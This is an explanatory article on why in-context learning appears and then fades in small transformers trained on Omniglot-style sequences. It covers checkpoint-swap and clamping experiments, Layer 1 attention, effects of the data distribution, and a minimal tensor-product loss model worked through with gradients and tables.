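| Output | 25 | 24 |

When a token attends to itself, the attention head still transforms the token's vector. Layer 1 can therefore add information about a label's class that Layer 2 couldn't get from the label's original vector.

In both columns, Layer 2 compares the final drawing with what Layer 1 has written at each label, attends to the best match, and copies that label. This fits the ablations of the trained network, where Layer 2's keys depended on Layer 1 but its queries hardly did.

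A simplified calculation shows how the two strategies can coexist. Suppose Layer 1 had only one head, which at each label token puts a weight *p* on the previous token and 1 − *p* on the label itself. Suppose also that the final X matches a copied X and the information stored for 24 equally well, with a score of *m*, and matches nothing else. On the Flip test, the two labels then receive the scores

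$$s_{25} = p\,m, \qquad s_{24} = (1-p)\,m, \qquad s_{25} - s_{24} = (2p-1)\,m .$$

The network follows the context when *p* is above one half and the training labels when *p* is below one half. On the ICL test (X 0 Y 1 X), the information stored for 0 and 1 is irrelevant, and the correct label leads by *pm*. On the CIWL test (A 24 B 41 X), the drawings in the context are irrelevant, and 24 leads by (1 − *p*)*m*. The network therefore passes both tests with any *p* between 0 and 1. The real network similarly passes both for millions of sequences while its Flip score falls.

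The real network has eight heads in Layer 1, and one kind of match may be stronger than the other, so the switch between strategies needn't happen at exactly one half. But each head's attention weights add up to one, so attending more to the label leaves less attention for the token before it. Singh and colleagues locate the competition between the strategies here, in Layer 1.

### The prototype hypothesis

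It's less clear what the network stores for each label. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the Layer 1 heads learn to map each label to a "prototypical embedding" of its class. The vector at 24 would then contain something like a typical drawing of X, and Layer 2 could compare the query with it just as it previously compared one drawing of X with another. They say this is hard to verify directly.

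The first is that the same information can appear in the network in many different forms. If a rotation *R* acts on both the queries and the keys, their dot products stay the same:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q\cdot k .$$

Two networks can therefore compute the same matches using entirely different directions, so researchers can't look for a prototype of X in a known place. In 2024, Singh and colleagues took Layer 1 from fully trained networks, fixed it in a new network, and trained the rest. Although all the trained networks had learned an induction circuit, the new network learned much faster when its Layer 1 came from a network that had started with the same initial weights. Otherwise, Layer 2 had to learn to read different directions.

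Making the comparison inside a single network could avoid this problem. For example, a Layer 2 head might produce nearly the same key for the label 24 as for an arbitrary label that carries a copied drawing of X. But superposition, the second difficulty, would make the result hard to interpret. The keys of unrelated classes may also be similar, and the match may be clear only across all eight heads together.

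The same Layer 2 seems to work with both kinds of input, which is indirect evidence for prototypes. Layer 2 would also work with both if the stored information were much cruder than a typical drawing, as long as it matched drawings of X better than drawings of most other classes.

### Swapping halves between checkpoints

To find out which part of the network causes the switch, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different stages of the same training run. They saved copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, throughout training and split each one into two halves. The first half is the embedding and Layer 1. The second half is Layer 2 and the output weights, which turn the final vector into scores for the labels. Let $N(s,t)$ be the network with its first half from time *s* and its second half from time *t*. The ordinary network at time *t* is then $N(t,t)$, and the network at the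 end of training, time *T*, is $N(T,T)$.

One experiment replaced the second half of every earlier checkpoint with the second half from the end of training, giving $N(t,T)$, and repeated the tests. After the initial flat stretch, the results closely followed the original curves. ICL appeared and faded, CIWL took over, and the Flip score rose and fell, even though the second half was the same throughout. So the final Layer 2, which comes from a network that no longer does ICL, still does ICL when its input comes from a Layer 1 at the right stage of training. The curves agree only after the flat stretch because Layer 2 in the original run first has to learn to match and copy.

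In the other experiment, they kept the first half fixed at a chosen time *s* and took the second half from successively later checkpoints ($N(s,t)$ for *t* after *s*). The accuracy curves became almost flat from time *s* onwards. Singh and colleagues write in their ICML slides that the patched checkpoints "act like the earlier point". For example, when the first half came from the period when ICL dominated, the network kept following the context even with a second half from much later.

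The second experiment isn't fully independent confirmation of the first, because the two overlap. If the network's second half comes from the end of training, the second experiment produces $N(s,T)$, which is also used in the first. The second experiment does add the stages in between.

Both experiments combine an older first half with a newer second half. Neither tests the opposite combination, $N(T,s)$, in which Layer 2 comes from the peak of ICL and Layer 1 from the end of training. Layer 2 might have learned something during the switch that CIWL needs, without losing anything that ICL needs, and both experiments would have given the same results. They do show that the later changes in Layer 2 can't cause the switch alone, and that changing the first half is enough to cause it once the final Layer 2 is in place. The claim that Layer 2 hardly changes is plausible but goes slightly beyond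 this evidence.

### Attention in Layer 1

The swaps can't separate Layer 1 from the embedding, since both are in the first half, so Singh and colleagues also tracked where each Layer 1 head attends from the two label tokens. Most of the attention goes to either the previous token or the label itself, and it shifts from the previous token to the label over training. The shift is clearest in Head 1, where previous-token attention appears and later fades. The patterns are similar on similar kinds of sequence, including the test sequences, so the shift is unlikely to be a reaction to unusual input.

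Two interventions show that ICL needs previous-token attention and CIWL doesn't, which attention patterns alone couldn't prove. In the main run, heads 1, 4 and 7 provide this attention. When Singh and colleagues switched them off in checkpoints from around the peak of ICL, between about 3 million and 15 million sequences, accuracy on the ICL test fell to chance. They also trained a network whose Layer 1 heads could never attend to the previous token. ICL didn't appear in that network, while CIWL developed much as usual.

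The embedding may still contribute to the switch. It includes the label vectors, which keep changing during training, and the position vectors, which can help a head attend to the previous token. "Layer 1 changes" is best read as "the first half of the network changes, most clearly in Layer 1's attention."

Layer 1 affects what Layer 2 copies as well as where it attends, so describing Layer 1 as moving from the previous token to the label is also a simplification. What Layer 2 copies already depended on Layer 1 in the 2024 networks, which learned only ICL. Singh and colleagues removed the outputs of some Layer 1 heads in one of these networks while preserving Layer 2's attention patterns. Removing the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%, but removing the other five reduced it to 34.27%. So even an ICL network can need Layer 1 heads that have little to do with finding the previous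 token. It isn't clear what those heads add to the values Layer 2 copies, or how much their role changes when CIWL takes over.

### How far the swaps support a causal claim

Each swap tests whether one half of the finished network affects its answer, but it doesn't explain why training changed the weights in that half. For example, Layer 2 might have affected how Layer 1 developed, since gradient descent adjusts both at once.

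Measurements like these, taken across a series of checkpoints, are called *progress measures*, and they can be misleading about learning. In 2024, Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint a perfect matching pattern to track how well the network had learned to copy, and copying seemed to emerge suddenly. When they instead supplied the pattern throughout training, the network learned to copy smoothly. The sudden change in the first measurement occurred because copying interacted with the other parts of the circuit, which were still developing.

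Singh acknowledges these pitfalls in his thesis but argues that the swaps are good enough for describing what the two layers do in normal training. He relies on interventions during training for the causal claims about how one strategy helps the other.

The difference matters most for the experiment with the fixed first half, because its second halves come from the ordinary run, where Layer 1 was free to change. If Layer 1 had stayed fixed during training, Layer 2 might have learned to match drawings with labels itself, as a one-layer network does. The experiment therefore can't show that freezing Layer 1 would make ICL permanent.

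The weights could also change a lot even when there is "little change" in behaviour. The network's confidence could change considerably without affecting in-context accuracy, and some heads could have changed which classes they handle while overall accuracy stayed the same.

The circuit analysis is based on one main run. For the runs with other seeds, Singh and colleagues report only accuracy curves, not the swaps or the roles of individual heads. The head numbers are meaningless in a network with different initial weights. The similar curves make a similar mechanism likely, though repeating the swaps would be a much stronger test.

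Strategies don't have to share components in this way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a small setting in which three learned components form the induction head and a separate one predicts the next token from memorised associations. CIWL has a use for the matching and copying that ICL needs because, unlike this memory-based strategy, it has to find something in the context.

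### What an induction head does

A Layer 2 head that matches and copies isn't enough to show that a network is using ICL, because in the network studied here, such heads remain after ICL has gone. On the training sequence X 24 Y 25 X, they attend to 24 under both strategies. Their induction strength on training data would therefore stay high throughout the switch, but the change is visible on the Flip test.

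Singh and colleagues still call the Layer 2 heads induction heads after the switch, even though the heads no longer follow arbitrary pairings in the context. Under Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition, a head can stop being an induction head while its own weights barely change, because an earlier layer now gives it different information.

Large language models also have different kinds of induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

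## How the slower strategy helps the faster one form and later shuts it out

The swaps between checkpoints show that ICL and CIWL can share a Layer 2, but not that one strategy makes the other easier to learn, because every swapped checkpoint came from a run in which both strategies developed together. To test whether one does help the other, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve, and held half of a network fixed while the other half learned.

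The table compares the three kinds of training data. As before, the labels in the standard data are 24 for X, 25 for Y, 37 for A and 41 for B.

| Training data | Example | Correct output | Strategies that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty (the standard run) | X 24 Y 25 X | 24 | ICL and CIWL |
| ICL-only | X 41 Y 37 X in one sequence, X 25 Y 24 X in another | 41 in one, 25 in the other | ICL |
| CIWL-only | A 24 B 41 X | 24 | CIWL |

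In ICL-only data, the labels are reshuffled for every sequence, so the model has no fixed labels to memorise. CIWL-only data has the same form as the CIWL test, so the context contains no example that ICL could match to the query.

### Holding part of a network fixed

Some of the experiments use *clamping*, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists control the activity of chosen neurons, inspired the method. The researchers fix part of the network's computation from the first step of training and train the rest with gradient descent. If the network then learns much faster, having to learn the fixed part was one of the things slowing it down.

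A 2024 study used clamping to find out why the induction circuit forms so suddenly after a long plateau. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern in Layer 1 hardly changed the shape of the loss curve. Supplying everything that Layer 1 contributes to matching shortened the drop in loss from 200,000 iterations to about 75,000. Supplying the whole matching operation removed the plateau.

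They concluded that the plateau comes from three parts that a network has to learn together: the previous-token step in Layer 1, the matching in Layer 2, and the copying of the label to the output. Matching and copying were quick to learn once the rest was in place.

The 2024 task was small, with 50 classes, one drawing per class and five labels, and a million sequences were enough to learn it. Adding classes slowed down matching and adding labels slowed down copying, and either change delayed the circuit.

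### In-context learning without a rival

The ICL-only data from 2025 is a much harder version of the same task, with 12,800 classes and 20 drawings of each. A network trained on it from scratch got stuck on a plateau and learned very slowly. The loss at the plateau should be near log 2, as in 2024, because the context again contains two labels.

On bursty data, the same kind of network learned ICL within about 3 million sequences. ICL forms faster when CIWL is also available than when ICL is the only way to lower the loss. If the two strategies only competed, one would expect CIWL to slow ICL down.

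That comparison doesn't prove that CIWL is responsible, since reshuffling the labels changes the task in other ways too. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on ICL-only data, using the Layer 2 and output weights from the end of the standard run, when the network had long since switched to CIWL. They kept these weights fixed and trained only the embedding and Layer 1. This network learned ICL quickly.

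The matching step shows how a Layer 2 built for CIWL could be useful for ICL. Let *x* be the vector of the query drawing and *x′* the vector of a drawing in the context. Layer 1 applies some matrix *M* to *x′* as it copies it into the next label. For one Layer 2 head, leaving out the rescaling of vectors, the score of that label is

$$s = (W_Q\,x)\cdot(W_K\,M\,x') .$$

The clamp fixes $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so training has to find an *M* that makes the score high when the two drawings belong to the same class. This is possible only if $W_Q$ preserves the differences between classes. CIWL also needs $W_Q$ to preserve these differences, because it has to tell a drawing of X from a drawing of Y to choose between 24 and 25.

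When matching and copying are already available, a Layer 1 head that starts to copy drawings into the labels that follow them lowers the loss immediately, so gradient descent strengthens it. In an ordinary run, CIWL can supply matching and copying as it develops, because it doesn't have to wait for a previous-token head. Even a one-layer network can learn CIWL, and each association it learns, such as the one between X and 24, immediately improves some predictions.

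The clamp includes the output weights as well as Layer 2, so some of the speed-up may come from the output weights and not from the attention heads. Learning the output weights is part of learning to copy, which takes longer with more labels, and here there are 12,800.

The clamped network's speed may also depend on its initial weights, as it did with the fixed Layer 1 in 2024. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped activity instead of weights in their main experiments that year. Clamping weights makes sense in the 2025 experiment, which tests whether ICL can reuse what the network learned for CIWL, but the paper doesn't report how the result varies with the seed.

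### A Layer 2 that had never been used for ICL

A more serious objection is that the standard run had used ICL for a long time before it settled on CIWL. Its Layer 2 might support ICL only because ICL had shaped it. In that case, the clamped run would show only that a network can quickly relearn a strategy when it keeps half of the old circuit.

To avoid this problem, Singh and colleagues trained a network on CIWL-only data, where ICL is never useful. They took Layer 2 and the output weights from various checkpoints of this run, clamped them in new networks, and trained those networks on ICL-only data. Using a binary search, they found that ICL could form with weights taken between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into the first run. With earlier or later weights, the new networks didn't learn ICL.

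This is the best evidence that CIWL helps ICL. Within that window, a Layer 2 that had never been part of an induction circuit could already do enough of the matching and copying for ICL to form. Weights from before the window presumably couldn't do enough of either. Singh and colleagues think that weights from after it had become too specialised in CIWL, since the CIWL-only data rewarded nothing else.

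The failure of the later weights also suggests that the objection was partly right. Layer 2 from the end of the standard run still supported ICL, but Layer 2 from late in the CIWL-only run did not, so the standard run must have preserved something useful that training on CIWL alone destroys. It could be left over from the ICL period, or bursty data may keep Layer 2 more flexible because the context always contains a matching drawing that the network can still make some use of.

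Well-trained output weights alone don't seem to be enough to help ICL form. By late in the CIWL-only run, the network had presumably become good at turning vectors into label scores, yet its weights from that stage didn't help ICL form.

The timing is harder to explain because ICL was already strong in the standard run after about 3 million sequences, while Layer 2 in the CIWL-only run became useful only after nearly 10 million. If CIWL developed at the same speed in both runs, it would have come too late to help ICL form.

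However, the two runs used different data, so their timing isn't directly comparable. On bursty data, both strategies benefit from better matching and copying in Layer 2, which could make that layer develop sooner. Clamping also requires a better Layer 2 than normal training does, because a half-formed Layer 2 can't keep improving along with Layer 1 once it is clamped.

The experiment therefore shows that CIWL can produce a Layer 2 that ICL can use, but not how much of that layer CIWL had produced by the time ICL appeared in the standard run. A more direct test would use the network whose Layer 1 heads could never attend to the previous token. That network trained on bursty data without ever learning ICL, so its Layer 2 after 3 million sequences would show what CIWL alone can produce by then.

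### When CIWL is already in place

ICL can benefit from CIWL only while CIWL is still incomplete. Singh and colleagues showed this by training checkpoints from the CIWL-only run further on bursty data, with no part of the network clamped. Networks from early checkpoints developed ICL for a while before CIWL took over again. Networks from later checkpoints kept using CIWL and never developed ICL, even though the new data allowed it.

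Early checkpoints thus give opposite results in the two experiments. ICL can't form when their Layer 2 is frozen, because that layer isn't good enough yet, but it does form when Layer 2 can keep learning.

There are at least two possible reasons why ICL can't develop in a network that has fully learned CIWL. One is that each label already attends to itself in Layer 1, and ICL would need some of that attention to go to the previous token. The other is that the network already solves almost every training sequence, so an induction circuit could reduce the loss only slightly and gradient descent would do little to form one.

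Singh and colleagues attribute the exclusion to competition between the strategies, which they observe in Layer 1. But the small remaining loss could also keep ICL out, even if the two strategies shared no components. The continued-training experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

### How the data affects the race

If ICL has to form before CIWL is complete, anything that makes memorising faster should weaken or prevent ICL. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that training on many classes favours ICL.

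In the two-layer network, ICL dominated CIWL for a time, with a Flip score above 0.5, only when there were many classes. With 1,600 classes and 20 drawings per class, ICL still appeared and faded, but the effect was smaller. With only five drawings per class, ICL never appeared, and the network developed some pure IWL.

Singh and colleagues suggest that CIWL forms too quickly in these cases for ICL to appear. This seems plausible because, with 1,600 classes instead of 12,800, the network has an eighth as many associations to learn, and each class is the query eight times as often.

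The 12-layer networks that Singh and colleagues trained in 2023 showed similar effects. More classes led to a higher peak in ICL and a slower decline. Increasing the number of drawings per class from 10 to 15 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper.

Across two datasets of 256,000 exemplar-label pairs each, ICL did much better with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160. ICL also did worse with 160 drawings per class than with 20 when the number of classes was the same.

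Variety within a class probably makes both strategies harder. The memory-based strategy slows down because the network has to memorise a label that works for more drawings, and ICL has to recognise that two different drawings belong to the same class. Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, so the larger classes presumably included flipped and rotated versions, which would make matching them much harder.

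ICL also peaked lower and faded sooner when the researchers replaced the drawings with vectors from a language model's vocabulary. That dataset had 3,200 classes of five vectors each, so the model had only 16,000 pairs to memorise.

Another set of experiments varied how evenly the classes appeared. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of the class with rank *x* is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. All classes are equally common when α is 0, and larger values concentrate the data on a few classes. With 1,600 classes and α = 1, the most common class accounts for about 13% of the data and the top ten for about 37%. With α = 2, these shares are 61% and 94%.

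With extreme skew (α = 2), where a network can get most answers right by memorising a handful of classes, ICL didn't emerge at all. With moderate skew (α = 1), ICL peaked much later and then declined slowly, possibly because most classes were rarer than in the uniform data and so took longer to memorise.

### Two rejected explanations

Singh and colleagues also tested other explanations for why ICL appears first. One was that a network must learn ICL before it can learn CIWL on bursty data. They rejected this because the network that couldn't attend to the previous token learned CIWL about as quickly without ICL.

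The same result suggests that the help is mostly one-way. If ICL had sped up CIWL by training the shared Layer 2, blocking ICL should have noticeably delayed CIWL. The experiments show that CIWL can help ICL form but give little sign that ICL helps CIWL, so the word "coopetition" may suggest more mutual benefit than there is.

The other explanation was that ICL appears because of lucky initial weights. It drew on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task as well as the whole network. If the initial weights happened to be close to an induction circuit, ICL might appear early for that reason alone.

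To test this, Singh and colleagues repeated the main run from the same initial weights, but with its three previous-token heads (1, 4 and 7) switched off throughout. ICL still appeared, only slightly later, and faded somewhat more slowly. Some of the other five heads must have taken over their role.

This shows that ICL doesn't depend on lucky initial weights in those three heads. It doesn't completely rule out the lottery ticket idea, since the other heads may also have had suitable initial weights, and the experiment didn't change Layer 2's initial weights. But ICL also appeared and faded with every model seed tried in the standard setup, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

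Singh and colleagues found similar evidence in their 2024 experiments, where they trained networks with only one active head in Layer 2, using a different head each time. All eight heads could learn the task, but some took longer than others. The initial weights seem to have more effect on when the induction circuit forms and which heads it uses than on whether it forms at all.

### Three conditions for a temporary strategy

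Singh and colleagues summarise their explanation as three conditions for the temporary appearance of ICL:

- **Useful:** ICL lowers the loss on the training data.
- **On the way:** ICL is close to the path that the network takes towards CIWL.
- **Fast:** ICL can form before CIWL is complete.

The bursty data is designed to make ICL useful. The continued-training experiment and the effects of the number of classes support the condition about speed. The shared Layer 2 and the clamped runs are evidence that ICL is on the way to CIWL.

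ICL can probably form without being on the way to another strategy. In a 2024 study, networks learned ICL from reshuffled labels when no other strategy could solve the task, but the task had only 50 classes. Help from CIWL seems to matter when the task is hard enough that an induction circuit would otherwise form very slowly.

Singh and colleagues describe the influence of CIWL on ICL as *backwards hysteresis*. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history. The influence is "backwards" because CIWL, which dominates later, affects ICL, which dominates earlier. This is possible because components of CIWL begin to form long before CIWL determines the network's answers.

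### A setting where memory comes first

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* analyses a simpler case, in which memory only hinders ICL. The network is a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each sequence contains four pairs of tokens followed by a query, and the network must predict the token paired with the query.

Some tokens are common and have a usual partner, which the network can memorise. The other tokens are rare. The researchers give each rare token a new random vector every time, so the network can't memorise its partner and has to find it in the context. Two numbers describe the data:

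- $f_r$ is the probability that the query is a rare token.
- $f_v$ is the probability that a common query has an unusual partner in the current sequence.

Suppose the network has memorised all the usual partners. For a share $f_r$ of the queries, its memory provides no answer. For a further share $(1-f_r)f_v$, its memory provides the wrong answer. On all other sequences the loss is already close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the learning of an induction circuit. The gradient that drives ICL is therefore

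$$\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{with memory}} \approx \big(f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v\big)\,\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{without memory}} .$$

For example, if a fifth of the queries are rare and a tenth of the common ones have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the gradient for ICL is about 28% of what it would be without the memory. The proof assumes that the memory is nearly perfect, the vocabulary is very large, and the query's usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the context by chance.

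The researchers also prove that if the relevant pair appears *b* times in a long context, the gradient for ICL is about *b* times as large as with one appearance. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that bursty data, which contains such repeats, favours ICL.

The formula, applied loosely to the experiments of Singh and colleagues, accounts for the exclusion of ICL. Their bursty data has no classes that are impossible to memorise and no label changes, so $f_r$ and $f_v$ are both zero. The factor is therefore also zero, and a network that has perfected its memory-based strategy gets no gradient towards ICL. This is the explanation based on the small remaining loss, and it doesn't require competition for Layer 1.

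However, the formula doesn't account for how the slower strategy helps the faster one form. On ICL-only data, memory is useless and the factor is 1, so by the formula ICL should form at least as fast as on bursty data. But Singh and colleagues' network got stuck on ICL-only data.

The memory in the 2026 paper works differently from CIWL. It maps the query directly to its usual partner through the output weights, without using an attention head, so it doesn't build any matching or copying that ICL could reuse. It also forms before ICL because it is easy to learn, with only 16 common tokens (eight pairs) in that paper's main experiment, compared with 12,800 classes in the coopetition experiments.

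Ablations confirm that the memory and the induction head are separate. With only the three components of the induction head, the network's accuracy on rare tokens was 75%, almost the same as the full network's 77%. With only the memory, its accuracy was 99% on a test of memorised pairs but 1% on rare tokens.

The full network scored only 22% on the test of memorised pairs, probably because the induction head copied wrong answers from the context. So the two mechanisms can interfere at the output even without sharing an attention head. ICL became dominant because 90% of the tokens in this experiment were rare. With so many rare tokens, the factor in the formula is at least 0.9, so the memory could have slowed ICL only slightly.

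The same paper has another experiment in which circuits do share a component. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use any two layers. The researchers trained several thousand such networks on rare tokens only, varying the initial strength of two matching components, and recorded which circuit won.

Small changes in the initial strengths could abruptly switch the outcome between the circuit in Layers 2 and 3 and either of the other circuits. The two circuits that use Layer 1 had no such sharp boundary between them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes them as cooperative because they share the previous-token head in Layer 1. The circuit in Layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same layers for different purposes.

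This fits the idea that circuits with a common component can help each other, but it is much weaker evidence than the clamped runs. All three circuits perform ICL, and the researchers inferred the cooperation from a map of which circuit dominated. They didn't supply the shared head in advance to test whether the circuits then formed faster.

The two circuits that share Layer 1 also appear to compete in some respects. The circuit in Layers 1 and 2 did better when the matching component of the circuit in Layers 2 and 3 started out strong, even though it doesn't use that component. The researchers think this strong start holds back the circuit in Layers 1 and 3, so the circuit in Layers 1 and 2 faces less competition.

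## The minimal mathematical model

To see whether shared and rival components are enough to make a strategy appear and then fade, Singh and colleagues wrote a loss function for four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**. The model has no drawings, labels or attention. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors, and each has a target, marked with a star.

- **a** stands for Layer 1 in the role that ICL needs, where labels attend to the previous token.
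- **d** stands for Layer 1 in the role that CIWL needs, where labels attend to themselves.
- **b** and **c** stand for the Layer 2 components that both strategies use. One can think of them as matching and copying.

A strategy works only if all its parts work, so the model multiplies the parts together. The *tensor product* **a** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c** is the array of all products $a_i b_j c_k$, with one number from each vector. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) contains the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 8. The error of each strategy is the squared distance between its product and the product of the targets:

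$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_{i,j,k} \big(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2, \qquad E_{\text{CIWL}} = \sum_{i,j,k} \big(d_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - d_i b_j c_k\big)^2 .$$

The loss combines the two errors with a penalty:

$$L = (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu_1)\, E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\, \lVert \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 .$$

The first term multiplies the two strategies' errors because either strategy can solve the task alone, so the term is small if either error is small. The penalty, α‖**a**‖²‖**d**‖², represents the competition for Layer 1 and is zero only when **a** or **d** is zero.

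The constant μ₁ makes ICL slightly worse than CIWL in the long run. A perfect ICL mechanism would otherwise bring the first term to zero, but μ₁ leaves some loss until CIWL is perfect too. If μ₁ and α are both positive, the loss is zero when **a** is zero and the other three vectors are at their targets, so the model ends up with CIWL alone.

### Why products cause plateaus

The products come from a simpler model that Singh and colleagues used in 2024 to explain why an induction circuit forms suddenly. That model has one strategy and three vectors, and its loss is half the error $E_{\text{ICL}}$ above.

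The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors. When all three are near zero, changing one of them hardly changes the product, so gradient descent barely moves them. Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The proof also shows roughly how flat the plateau is. A small step of size ε from zero towards the targets lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³. With only two vectors, the reduction would be proportional to ε². For ε = 0.1, ε³ is 0.001 and ε² is 0.01. A circuit with more parts therefore takes longer to leave the plateau.

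A calculation that isn't in the paper shows how large this effect can be. If we replace each vector with a single number, set every target to 1, and start all the numbers at the same small value, they stay equal as they grow. Their shared value *x* grows at the rate *x*²(1 − *x*³) with three factors, *x*(1 − *x*²) with two, and 1 − *x* with one. The table shows how long *x* takes to reach 0.5, in arbitrary units of time.

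| Factors to learn | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Two | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Three | 8.1 | 98 |

With one factor, the starting value barely matters. With three, a starting value ten times smaller makes the wait about twelve times longer.

Singh and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the 2024 model. Fixing **c** at its final value made learning faster, but the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. When they fixed both **b** and **c**, the loss fell smoothly and exponentially. They used this result to guide the clamping experiments on real networks.

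One of those experiments tests the product idea more closely. The researchers fixed the attention of one Layer 2 head to favour the correct label by a chosen amount, then trained the rest of the network. For example, the head might put a weight of 0.7 on the correct label and 0.3 on the other, a difference of 0.4. With all the weight on the correct label, the loss fell exponentially. As they reduced the difference, the loss fell more slowly but at first still smoothly, and at zero the usual plateau and sudden drop returned.

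The product model gives a similar result. If matching has a fixed quality *m* and the network has only copying left to learn, the remaining error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to *m*². At *m* = 0.4, the rate is about a sixth of its value at *m* = 1. A partly learned component can therefore help the others develop, and CIWL would have to help ICL in this way.

Simulations don't usually start near zero, but gradient descent can bring the vectors close to the saddle point before the part of their product that matches the right answer has had time to grow. A random vector of 20 numbers typically has a cosine of only about 0.2 with its target, in either direction, so the product of three such vectors has an overlap of about 0.01 with the right answer. Almost all of the product is error, which gradient descent reduces by shrinking the vectors.

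### What the settings control

The settings of the 2025 model are the preference μ₁, the strength of competition α, and the sizes of the vectors. The sizes determine how fast each strategy develops. In the published simulation, **a**, **b** and **c** contain 20 numbers each, and **d** contains 160.

Singh and colleagues divide each squared distance by a factor that depends on the size of the array, to avoid tuning the learning rate. If that factor is the number of entries, changing one number in **a** affects 1/20 of the ICL error, while changing one number in **d** affects 1/160 of the CIWL error. The gradient for each number in **d** is then about an eighth as large, which makes CIWL the slower strategy.

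This is a reasonable way to represent the real circuits, since attending to the previous token is one rule for all labels, while CIWL has to store something for each of 12,800 labels. But the researchers chose the sizes to produce a difference in speed, and didn't calculate 160 from the number of classes.

The model meets the three conditions that Singh and colleagues list in their ICML talk. ICL is useful because lowering its error lowers the loss. Learning it is a step toward CIWL because the two share **b** and **c**, and it is fast to learn because **a** is smaller than **d**.

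### The gradients

The dynamics are easier to follow with single numbers instead of vectors and with every target equal to 1. This simplification isn't in the paper. The loss becomes

$$L = \big((1-abc)^2 + \mu_1\big)(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\, a^2 d^2 .$$

Gradient descent moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. For *a* and *d*, the movements are

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2bc\,(1-abc)\,(1-dbc)^2 \;-\; 2\alpha\, a\, d^2,$$

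$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = 2bc\,(1-dbc)\,\big((1-abc)^2+\mu_1\big) \;-\; 2\alpha\, a^2 d .$$

In each line, the first part pulls the number towards its target and the second part, from the competition, pushes it towards zero.

The pull on *a* contains the factor (1 − *dbc*)², which is the remaining CIWL error. As *d* approaches its target, this factor goes to zero, so the pull disappears. The competition grows with *d*², so it is then at its strongest and drives *a* toward zero.

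The pull on *d* contains the ICL error plus μ₁, so some pressure toward CIWL remains even if ICL is perfect. CIWL, however, can remove the pressure toward ICL. This asymmetry makes ICL transient in the model.

For a given *d*, we can calculate where *a* would settle. With *b* = *c* = 1, the two parts of its gradient balance when

$$a = \frac{(1-d)^2}{(1-d)^2 + \alpha d^2} .$$

The table shows this value for α = 0.1.

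| *d* | Remaining CIWL error | Where *a* settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

ICL stays nearly intact until CIWL is about half learned, and most of the decline happens while *d* goes from 0.7 to 0.9. The two strategies can therefore coexist for a while, as they do in the real network.

The cooperation shows up in the gradient for *b*:

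$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2ac\,(1-abc)\,(1-dbc)^2 \;+\; 2dc\,(1-dbc)\,\big((1-abc)^2+\mu_1\big) .$$

Both parts are positive while *a*, *c* and *d* are positive and below their targets, so both strategies improve *b*. The same is true of *c*. If all four numbers start at the same small value and μ₁ = 0.1, the pull on *b* is about 2.1 times as strong as with ICL alone.

The model includes both possible reasons why fully learned CIWL prevents ICL from forming, the small remaining loss and the competition for Layer 1. The small remaining loss is enough by itself. When α is zero, there is no competition, but ICL still can't form because nothing increases *a* once CIWL is fully learned. If ICL had formed earlier, it would stay, because only competition can reduce *a* in this model.

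### When a preference for CIWL makes ICL fade

Suppose ICL has just formed, so that *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, with *b* and *c* fixed at 1. The total loss is μ₁, and the pull on *d* is 2μ₁. The next stage depends on whether *d* can grow despite the competition.

Take μ₁ = α = 0.1, the values in the published simulation. While *a* is still close to 1, the competition would stop *d* at

$$d \approx \frac{\mu_1}{\mu_1+\alpha} = 0.5 .$$

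But at *d* = 0.5, *a* has already fallen to about 0.91. This weakens the competition and increases the ICL error, and both changes let *d* grow further. That lowers *a* again, and the process continues until *a* = 0 and *d* = 1.

With μ₁ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the same estimate gives *d* = 0.09. *a* has fallen only to about 0.999, so the competition is almost unchanged and *d* stops growing. The system stays there with a loss of about 0.009, even though a loss of zero is possible. A long-run advantage for CIWL isn't enough to make ICL fade when *b* and *c* are fixed.

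The table shows where the system ends up for other values of μ₁, with α = 0.1, *b* = *c* = 1, and starting values *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.

| μ₁ | Final *a* | Final *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

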